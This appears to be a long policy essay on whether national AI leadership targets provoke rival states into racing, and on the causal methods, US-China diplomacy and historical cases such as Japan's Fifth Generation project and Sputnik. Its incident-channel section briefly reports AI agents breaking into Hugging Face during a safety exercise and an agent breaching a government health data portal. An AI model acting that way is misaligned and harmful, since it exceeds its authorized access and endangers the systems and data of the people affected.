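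*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports a simulation in which the policy has no effect but the groups are on different trends. The standard analysis found a false effect in about 72% of samples, and in 25% of those that passed the test for earlier trends. The test removed many false findings in this case, but the error rate was still five times the intended 5%.

Two recent proposals make more careful use of gaps between the groups' trends before a policy. In *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025) ask researchers to decide beforehand how large a gap they will accept. If the gap exceeds that limit, researchers give no estimate of the policy's effect. If it is smaller, they give an estimate with a margin of error widened to allow for the gap. When Mikhaeil and Harshaw re-analysed a Vietnamese experiment that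 abolished district councils, they gave estimates for tap water and cultural programmes but none for agricultural centres, because the earlier trends were too far apart. Their method assumes that, without the policy, the groups would have diverged no more afterwards than they had before. A shock like ChatGPT could break that assumption.

De Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, tests whether the gap in growth after a policy is unusually large compared with earlier gaps. In the invented example, targeted firms grew faster by 1 a year both before and after the target, so there is no sign of an effect. This approach allows for a steady difference in growth, but the typical size of the gaps must be stable and the data must cover many earlier years. With only four earlier gaps, the newest would be the largest of the five by chance one time in five.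 Few countries have long, consistent records of AI investment, and their definitions of AI have changed.

Another problem arises when a study covers places that adopted a policy in different years, as countries did with AI targets. A common type of regression can compare late adopters with early ones, even though the early adopters may still be responding to their own policy. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) reviews newer methods that avoid this comparison. Abadie and colleagues consider the problem real in theory but unlikely to overturn most results in practice, so it probably matters less for AI targets than the choice of comparison group.

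### Share prices around an announcement

An event study measures an outcome just before and after a dated announcement, often a share price, because investors can react within minutes while a data centre takes years to build. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the standard procedure. The researcher chooses an event window, such as the day of the announcement and the day after, and uses an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return predicted from the market.

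Suppose a chip company's shares rise by 5% on the day a government announces an AI target, while the whole market rises by 2%. Over the previous 250 trading days, the company's shares typically moved by 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. The predicted return is therefore 3%, and the remaining 2% is the abnormal return.

Only the surprising part of an announcement should move a company's share price. If a target would add 5% to the company's value and investors already think it 80% likely, the price has already risen by about 4%, and the announcement adds only 1%. A small abnormal return may therefore mean that the target was unimportant or that investors already expected it. Measuring returns over a longer period would capture more of the early reaction, but it would also include the effects of more unrelated news, such as a rival's new model or a change in interest rates.

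The method also can't separate the effect of a target from that of a subsidy announced in the same speech, and a share price measures expected profits rather than investment. If the government offers to pay for a data centre that a company had already decided to build, the company's profits and share price should rise even though the subsidy adds no investment. The price reaction may also be a poor guide to future profits. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online textbook, cites 2026 research on company takeovers which found that the reaction on the day of the announcement was unrelated to the value the deals later created.

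### When one state's target follows another's

The claim that one country's target prompted another's is hard to test for the same reasons. The UAE announced its AI vision three months after China published its plan, but both governments had seen the same advances in AI, and Emirati officials may have begun their work before China's plan came out. States that publish targets also tend to have been interested in AI already. They would probably have produced more plans and spent more money than other states even if no rival had announced a target.

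A rival may also respond to the computing centres or export restrictions that accompany a target rather than to the target itself. Its officials may act before the announcement if diplomats or spies warn them of it. A minister can also relabel an already planned programme as a response to the foreign challenge.

Finding an unaffected comparison group is even harder for states than for firms, since every government could read China's 2017 plan. Comparing countries that see China as a rival with countries that don't would not isolate the plan's effect, because the rivals include the United States, whose technology industry gave it many other reasons to invest. With only two great powers, a study also can't average out chance events such as an election or a recession. Abadie and colleagues warn that comparisons of just two places are likely to mislead for this reason, even when the places' trends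 would have been parallel on average.

The order of events can also mislead. Suppose a government responds to a foreign target by raising its research budget in 2018 and then announces its own target in 2019. A researcher studying the 2019 target would find that spending was already rising and might conclude that foreign competition had nothing to do with it. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) covers the general case, in which a place's results already include the effects of policies elsewhere before it adopts its own. An earlier trend therefore doesn't always mean that the comparison is invalid.

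### A comparison that would isolate the announcement

A government that wanted to measure the announcement effect could draw lots. It could divide a large number of separate industries into four groups and give them a leadership target, money, both or neither, without warning. Independent accountants would define AI investment before the draw, so that nobody could relabel old spending afterwards. The industries would also need to have little to do with one another, to limit spillovers. The results might look like this, with each figure showing the average rise in investment per firm over two years, in millions:

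| | No money | Money |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 4 | 6 |
| Target | 4 | 7 |

In these invented results, money alone adds 2, and a target adds 1 only when money accompanies it, perhaps because firms don't believe an unfunded promise. A researcher who compared only the group with both to the group with neither would find a rise of 3 and might attribute all of it to the target.

No government runs its AI policy as a randomized experiment, and a national target can't apply to a random half of the country. The nearest evidence would come from comparing surprise targets, some with funding and some without, with similar funding that had no target attached. It would also help if a government announced a target several months before revealing any budget, since investment decisions made in between could not be a response to the money unless firms had guessed it was coming. The American order of January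 2025 announced no funding, but it promised looser rules and followed an election that gave companies time to prepare.

Researchers can also look for targets that governments set for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Juhász and colleagues discuss South Korea's drive into heavy industry, which President Park Chung-hee launched because the military threat had changed, at a time when even the World Bank would not fund the projects. An AI target that a leader announced to meet an election timetable might serve the same purpose. Juhász and colleagues also stress that such cases are limited, because even a perfect experiment with random subsidies shows only what random subsidies do, while real governments choose industries through expert advice, lobbying or both.

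A test for a race would need a target that surprised foreign governments. The evidence would be most convincing if a country announced a target with no money, rules or new technology attached, and a rival then changed a budget or testing requirement it had already settled. States that did not see the first country as a rival would also have to keep their plans unchanged. Records of the rival's internal discussions would then help show whether officials acted because of the target or used it to justify something they already wanted.

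## Government documents and diplomacy: whether one state's target prompts another's

The private records that would show whether one government's target caused another's are mostly closed, so the next best evidence is published plans and officials' explanations. A plan that names a rival's target shows that its writers knew of the target and thought it worth mentioning, but they might have written much the same plan without it.

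### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Chinese ministries had started work before the White House published its first AI reports, so the plan that China's State Council released nine months after those reports was not necessarily a reply to them.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May, four Chinese ministries and agencies issued a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market of about 100 billion yuan by 2018. In October, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. Neither set a year for American leadership, but the second included charts showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo.

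AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017, and the State Council released its plan eight weeks later. The plan notes that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy, which is consistent with the American reports having influenced it, though it doesn't single out the United States. Two professors who had advised the government on AI policy gave more credit to AlphaGo, telling the New York Times in July 2017 that its win over Lee Sedol had been a sort of Sputnik moment.

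If they were right, a company's demonstration of AlphaGo did more to influence Beijing than anything Washington had announced. The American reports may have helped by convincing Chinese officials that Washington took AI seriously, but they can't explain a Chinese plan that came out five months before them. Since AlphaGo gave both governments a reason to write something, the order of their documents is weak evidence of which government was responding to the other.

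### China's target in American documents

China's target had a clearer effect in Washington. In May 2018 Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, sent President Trump a memo asking for a national AI strategy. He argued that the United States was not keeping pace with the ambitious plans of China and other countries, the New York Times reported that August. A senior official was using a rival's plan as a reason for his own country to have one, as the racing argument assumes states do.

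But the memo doesn't prove that China's target prompted the American order. Trump signed the order on AI leadership in February 2019, nine months after the memo, when Mattis had already resigned. It doesn't mention China or its goal for 2030. In those nine months, the United States and China had begun a tariff war, and Congress had created a commission on AI and national security. Mattis also had a departmental interest, since the Pentagon set up its own AI centre in June 2018 and a national strategy would have strengthened its case for funds.

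That commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was much more direct. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. They used that target as part of their case for asking Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

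China's target was only one part of the commissioners' case. They also judged that China was already a peer in many areas of AI, and they would have had the evidence for that even if the State Council had never published a date. A date makes the threat easier to explain to a legislator, which may have been the target's main contribution.

Taking the target seriously did not rule out cooperation either. The same report recommended asking China and Russia to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024, as the Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) reports.

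### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The timing of a government document can wrongly suggest that it responds to another country. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Trump signed his order on AI dominance three days later. But the Republican Party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and the new order doesn't mention China.

Two more announcements came close together in July. The White House published its action plan on the 23rd, and on the 26th Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. Three days was too short for either government to have drafted its plan in response to the other's. Trump had set his advisers' deadline in January, and the Shanghai conference is an annual event. However, the American plan does name China,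 and it recommends countering Chinese influence in international bodies and closing gaps in export controls.

The White House set out its research priorities for the 2027 budget in a memo to agency heads that September. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* quotes the memo, in which Trump's budget and science directors warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed and our adversaries pursue whole-of-nation approaches". This comes close to officially stating that rivals' efforts require a response, but the warning concerns how rivals organise themselves and doesn't mention a target that any of them had announced. The White House also sends agencies such a memo every year, so it would have produced one without a Chinese plan. It asked for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems as well as on making them more capable.

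China's documented reactions are to American actions rather than American slogans. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chan (2026) credits measures by two US administrations with sharply accelerating China's chip programme. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through such controls.

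Chan reports that the American company Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese firms supplied nearly 41% of it in 2025. Some of this shift would have happened without new effort from Beijing, because customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips must buy something else. China had also set a goal in 2014 of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Even so, an export ban directly harms Chinese firms, and Chinese planners responded to it in their own document. There is no comparable evidence that they changed a plan because an American president promised dominance.

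### Similar strategies without a clear borrower

If governments copy one another's AI strategies, the texts should look alike. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the AI policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany in *Talking AI into Being* (2022) and found their arguments strikingly similar. Each government presents AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, appeals to past national achievements and foreign competition, and offers its own leadership as the answer. But the futures they describe are very different and reflect each country's politics and economy.

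We would expect that pattern if governments borrowed one another's language but kept their own aims, or if officials in all four capitals had read the same consultants' reports and watched the same Go matches. Comparing the finished texts can't distinguish between these explanations. To show borrowing, a researcher would need to trace particular phrases or goals from one document to the next, and use dated drafts to show that the second government didn't already have them. Even then, a copied phrase would be weak evidence of racing, because governments also copy policies, such as those on road safety, from countries they aren't trying to beat.

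### Whether the two states are in the same race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the classic case against leadership rhetoric. It identifies three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it favours speed over careful discussion and makes rivals harder to work with. The talk may also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety. Finally, somebody may win the race, which would concentrate power in the winner's hands. The paper explains how these harms could arise but does not measure how often a speech in one capital changes a decision in another.

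Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, told a September 2026 feature on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, that China "very much sees it as a race" and wants to be the leading force in AI. In the same feature, China's foreign ministry complains that "narratives of threat" hinder global governance of the technology. Beijing is evidently aware of the American rhetoric, but the complaint does not show that China has sped up its AI development in response.

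The rival view is that the two states want different things. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Kyle Chan argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies the contest. The leading American laboratories want artificial general intelligence and compete mostly with one another to build it first, while Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders believe in the technology but have not staked their strategy on matching the human mind. In his testimony, he also reads the 2017 plan as a programme for putting AI to work across the economy.

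In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain lasting economic power from a general-purpose technology more by adopting it across many industries than by inventing it or dominating the newest sector. In the decades before the First World War, Germany led in much of science and in the chemical industry, but the United States was better at training engineers and spreading new manufacturing methods, and its economy pulled further ahead. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than talk of a race implies, and a government that accepted Ding's argument would see little to gain from cutting tests to release a model sooner.

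On the podcast, David Edelman, who worked on cyber policy in Obama's White House, adds that Americans often cite the race after the fact to justify policies they want for other reasons. The host, Ryan Hass, notes that the Trump administration uses the race to explain both its drive for more energy and its resistance to regulating AI companies. But Edelman doesn't think the race is only an American invention. He sees it as more of a political tool in the United States and more "baked into" politics and economics in China, which is nearly the opposite of what Chan's contrast might suggest.

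The two readings are partly compatible. An article in American Affairs holds that Beijing indisputably wants international AI leadership but measures success differently. Even so, a state that cares mainly about factory robots can still fear a rival's hacking tools. Chan rejects the idea of one overall race, but he wants America to keep its lead in cyber capabilities. He says it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as capable as Mythos, a system from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities, and could test it on American defences. If Chinese officials reason the same way about American models, the two states could race over cyber weapons while pursuing separate goals in medicine and manufacturing.

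Much depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. Trump has dismissed proposals for an industry-wide slowdown because Chinese developers might close the gap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the underlying belief that China would race on regardless one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. In formal models, Trump's view corresponds to a prisoner's dilemma and Graylin's to something closer to a trust dilemma, in which reassurance could work. This is untested because neither government has offered the other a verifiable slowdown.

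Edelman suggests that American policy may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks Xi would have called for domestically made chips anyway, but that American restrictions, statements and actions against particular companies may have strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing who wanted to fund them. Since he includes statements, the racing language might be partly to blame. Outsiders can't tell how much, and he concedes that "we may never know".

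### The summits and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The two governments returned to the subject in 2026, while competing over almost everything else in the field. Their officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump then received Xi in Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported on 26 September that they had agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

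The incident channel was a response to recent breaches by AI agents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would need several things neither side had announced. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and appoint technical staff to handle them.

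The United States and China did not agree on a name for their dialogue. The White House announced it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use his term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept to "AI". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China also counted the September talks as the first round and expected the next in November, while the American administration described the November session as the first.

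Trump's own position shifted in the autumn. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump met Xi again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would write them.

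Bessent also said on television that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. That would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and Xinhua's, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems and that Washington has not explained what counts as human involvement. It could mean that an officer must approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

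It is also unclear whether the dialogue met its November deadline. In September the White House said the dialogue would be held by then, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, gave the date as the 27th. No public account confirms that officials met that day. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that does not replace the detailed work planned for the dialogue. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, the tasks were to include defining a major risk and settling how quickly each side must report an incident, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't.

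These talks count against the strongest version of the racing argument, which holds that two governments that have each promised to lead can only speed up. In Shenzhen, Trump restated the American claim to world leadership in the same week that he announced the joint guardrails. But the two governments have given up little in these talks. Neither has published a testing rule or accepted a delay to any system, and an incident channel reduces the danger of a misunderstanding without requiring either to slow down. The talks therefore don't show that the race is only rhetoric for voters.

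Washington has made no concessions on chips. Trump said after the summit that he would sell China only older ones and could accept selling none. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued after the September summit that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Before Shenzhen, Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more room to approve talks, though he considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely. Both remarks resemble the models in which the perceived gap between rivals affects their willingness to hold back, and neither gives much weight to the two governments' announced targets.

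### Competition for other countries

The two governments are also competing over who should write AI rules for other countries. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, and its foreign ministry repeated this while praising the new dialogue in September. Li's proposed organisation would give Beijing another forum. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen.

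The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that the Trump administration is urging allies to weaken their own controls on AI. It attributes this partly to the influence of the race narrative and partly to the technology companies that supported Trump in return for freedom to operate as they like. This claim is about allies' domestic laws, so it isn't evidence that Washington has told countries to stay out of a Chinese framework. It does suggest that a leadership contest could reduce safety margins in countries that never tried to win it.

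## Historical cases: how rivals responded to earlier technology announcements

Some files from older technology contests are open to historians, unlike the private records on AI targets. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that it would build a new kind of computer, and within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had programmes of their own. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit, and American spending on space and science rose steeply. Of the two cases, only the Japanese one tests how rivals respond to a stated aim, because Sputnik was an achievement.

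### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to run for ten years from 1982. MITI defined the fifth generation by its intended abilities to reason, understand language and translate, whereas engineers had defined earlier generations by parts such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The project's researchers focused on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them, and on machines with many processors running at once.

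By 1992 MITI had spent a little over 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at that year's exchange rate. The researchers had built working parallel machines, but few companies wanted them because ordinary workstations had improved so quickly. MITI gave the software away.

In 1981, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was only an aim, but it was credible to foreign officials because they knew Japanese firms had recently taken large shares of the markets for cars, consumer electronics and memory chips.

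### An American programme in search of an argument

The main American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. The two historians interviewed most of the main figures and obtained many internal papers, some from former employees.

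The wish for a large American computing programme predated Japan's announcement. Robert Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. Cuts in the mid-1970s had left researchers short of money, and he thought chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. His office's budget had recovered to $82 million by 1982, but he wanted far more. He suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, which happened to be when MITI was presenting its project.

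In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the sum by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to outspend the United States five to one on general AI technology. In the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the threat. DARPA published the plan that October as *Strategic Computing* (1983). Its summary and opening chapters don't mention Japan. They argue that outnumbered American forces would need machines able to adapt to an enemy's surprises. Chips, parallel computers and AI stayed at the centre of the programme throughout, so Kahn and Cooper seem to have chosen their reasons to support a programme they already wanted.

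Cooper later said much the same. After visiting Japan, he and Kahn thought the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. The dates and drafts support his account, although retired officials sometimes exaggerate their own shrewdness.

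The argument worked because Congress was more worried about Japan than DARPA was. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA as part of the answer. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. The October plan still budgeted $50 million for that year, so Battista's alarm does not appear to have made the programme bigger at the start, though it probably made approval easier. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December.

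Roland and Shiman think it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without Japan. They list the Fifth Generation as one of four things that shaped it, along with Kahn's technical ambitions, his uneasy partnership with Cooper and Reagan's military build-up. The build-up is a serious rival explanation, because Reagan's officials planned to double the defence budget in five years, which would have left room for new computer research whatever MITI did. The most likely effect of the Japanese plan was to get Kahn more money, or to get it sooner, for work he would have proposed anyway, though the archives don't show how much more.

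DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, about two and a half times what MITI spent on the project that had helped to justify it. The programme never produced the promised machine intelligence, and DARPA cancelled both the driverless military vehicle and the computerised assistant for fighter pilots. Its speech recognition work met or exceeded its goals, and the American military used a logistics planner from the programme in the 1991 Gulf War. By then the programme's managers had largely given up on intelligent machines and turned to fast computers for scientific calculation, and the programme ended quietly in June 1993.

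DARPA's plan also drew objections about safety. It envisaged vehicles that could carry out attack missions on their own, and expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to be almost completely automated. A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, argued that computers were too unreliable for such decisions. A Japanese project on translation and reasoning had helped to win money for American research on autonomous weapons. Since the weapons didn't materialise, the case can't show whether DARPA would have tested them less carefully because of Japan.

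### The companies' response

American computer firms formed a consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been writing to company presidents in alarm about the Japanese plan. Partly because of him, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida in early 1982. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies, which shared the cost of research and had first use of the patents. Roland and Shiman put the total investment at $300 million over the next eight years.

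MITI's announcement motivated the companies less than this sequence suggests. They were already losing sales to Japanese chipmakers. The Pentagon had also started a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the Fifth Generation, so American efforts were already increasing. MCC helped bring about a 1984 law that reduced the antitrust damages joint research ventures could face. Its best-known AI project, an attempt to write down common sense as millions of rules, became a separate company in the 1990s, and the members voted to close the consortium in 2000.

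### Britain and the European Community

Japan's plan had a clearer influence on Britain. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference where MITI presented the project. In July 1982 John Butcher, a junior industry minister, told Parliament that Britain supported this kind of technology "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard, 1982). He had appointed a committee under John Alvey, a senior engineer at British Telecom, to advise on what more to do. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, Alvey (1983) states that the government set up the committee in response to the Japanese programme.

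The committee reported in the autumn of 1982, and the Alvey Programme began the next year. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives its funding as £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. Margaret Thatcher's ministers argued that government should withdraw from the market, but a foreign threat gave them a reason to make an exception. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, set out to explain why they had put public money into a fast-growing industry.

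Even so, some people in Britain had wanted such a programme before Japan announced its plan. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* reports that battles between departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers had held up a British effort until Alvey's committee resolved the disputes. The Japanese plan may have settled an argument among people who already agreed that something should be done.

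The British treated Japan as a possible partner as well as an opponent. Japan had invited them to take part in its project, and Hansard (1985) records that managers from the project's research institute visited Britain that October, returning a visit by an Alvey delegation.

The reference entry *Alvey Programme* reports that the programme's funding shrank progressively from 1988. The University of Manchester's *To Every Thing There Is a Season* (2018), written by one of the programme's official evaluators, calls it the largest British initiative of its kind. Its achievements are less clear. A review published by Maxapress criticises even a book co-written by Alvey's former director for not assessing the difference the programme made to Britain's capabilities. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

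The European Community approved its own programme, ESPRIT, initiated by commissioner Étienne Davignon, on 28 February 1984, according to CVCE's *Council Decision on the ESPRIT Programme (28 February 1984)*. A French article in the same archive gives the planned Community funding as about 750 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for 1984 to 1988, after a pilot year capped at 11.5 million.

Japan's influence on ESPRIT is harder to isolate. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists the official aims as making European industry competitive in the 1990s, encouraging firms to cooperate across borders and preparing common standards. European firms were struggling against American as well as Japanese competitors, so Davignon could have made much the same case for ESPRIT without the Fifth Generation.

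ESPRIT also outlasted the Japanese project. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 11 April 1988* (1988) renewed it, and CORDIS's *RTD programme in the field of information technologies (1990-1994)* gives a budget of 1,338 million ECU for the third phase. By the end of that phase, MITI had long since stopped claiming that its project would transform computing. A programme started in response to a rival can gain its own supporters and continue after the rival's plan has failed.

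In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven argues that the project affected other countries mainly by changing how their governments organised research. European companies and universities had barely worked together before, and afterwards governments paid them to do so. If he is right, much of the response was to copy Japan's way of organising research, which could raise spending without making anyone less careful.

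### Sputnik and the missile gap

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year of 1957 to 1958. Four days later the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov said his country would launch one too. American officials did not treat this as an emergency, and their satellite project, Vanguard, continued at a modest pace until the Soviet Union launched its satellite.

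Roland and Shiman describe how, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower created the agency that later became DARPA, then NASA to run the civilian space programme, and won a law to train more scientists and engineers. His response combined acceleration with some restraint. The new defence agency's first job was partly to rein in the armed services, at a time when the Army was proposing a base on the moon.

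US federal spending on research rose steeply after Sputnik. NASA's predecessor had spent about $76 million in the fiscal year before the launch, mostly on aircraft research. NASA spent about $400 million in 1960 and $5.9 billion in 1966. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, grew from $40 million in 1957 to $134 million in 1959. Total federal spending on research and development roughly tripled, from about $4.5 billion in 1957 to about $15 billion in 1965.

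Sputnik accounts for only part of the growth in US research and space spending. Federal research spending was already growing quickly before the launch because of missile work. Most of NASA's growth came after April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. President Kennedy responded by promising to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade.

The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was a mistaken inference from the launch of Sputnik. A rocket that could launch Sputnik could also carry a warhead to America, and in December 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union might have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the belief, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union had no lead. By September,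 satellite photographs had led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was lower.

The United States kept expanding its forces even after the correction, and eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for how far behind the Soviet Union was.

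Haste also led to a deadly accident in October 1960. Soviet engineers were repairing a fuelled intercontinental missile on its launch pad, under pressure to fly it before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, when its second stage ignited. The fire killed dozens of people, and by some counts more than 100. The arms race was not the only cause, because the deadline was partly ceremonial, but officials clearly accepted less safety to get a weapon sooner.

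### Answering an aim and answering an achievement

The Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it aimed to launch a satellite and did so in 1957, but Washington responded only to the launch. The comparison is useful because the countries and the technology were the same both times. In formal models, the announcement counts as cheap talk and the launch as a costly signal. AlphaGo's victory, which Chinese advisers credited with prompting their country's 2017 plan, was also an achievement rather than an announced aim.

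But rivals do sometimes respond to an announced aim. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, had been asking for a satellite since 1954, and received formal approval in January 1956, six months after the White House announced the American one. Like Kahn, he had a project ready and a foreign announcement that helped him sell it. By contrast, the Soviet leadership did not commit to landing a cosmonaut on the moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced his goal and began to fund it. Korolev wanted that project too, so having an advocate was not always enough to bring a quick response.

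These episodes suggest how a leadership target could raise a rival's spending. Specialists abroad read the announcement and warn their government. People who already want money for similar work use the warning to argue for funding, and legislators who can't judge the technology approve the budget because they fear falling behind. The new programme follows domestic priorities, as when DARPA turned a contest over reasoning machines into plans for military vehicles. This can happen even if everyone involved is wrong about the rival and the officials making the argument don't believe it.

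Two cases can't show how often rivals respond to technology announcements. Historians remember the Fifth Generation and Sputnik largely because rivals responded, and they rarely write histories of announcements that foreign governments ignored, like Sedov's. A fair estimate would need a list of technology targets chosen without regard to what followed them.

The sums also don't show how large an effect on AI would be. Governments paid for nearly all of the space race and much of the computer research of the 1980s, so an official who won an argument in Congress could change total spending directly. Private companies now pay for most advanced AI development, so a minister alarmed by a foreign target controls a much smaller share of the money.

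## Rules and company conduct: whether racing has shortened safety margins

Governments pay for only part of AI development, but they write the rules for developers. If leadership targets make AI less safe, the signs should be weaker rules or less testing by companies before they release a model. Both have happened in the United States since 2025. It is harder to show that rivalry with another state was the cause, because the companies also compete with one another and would like fewer rules anyway.

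### China as an argument against regulation

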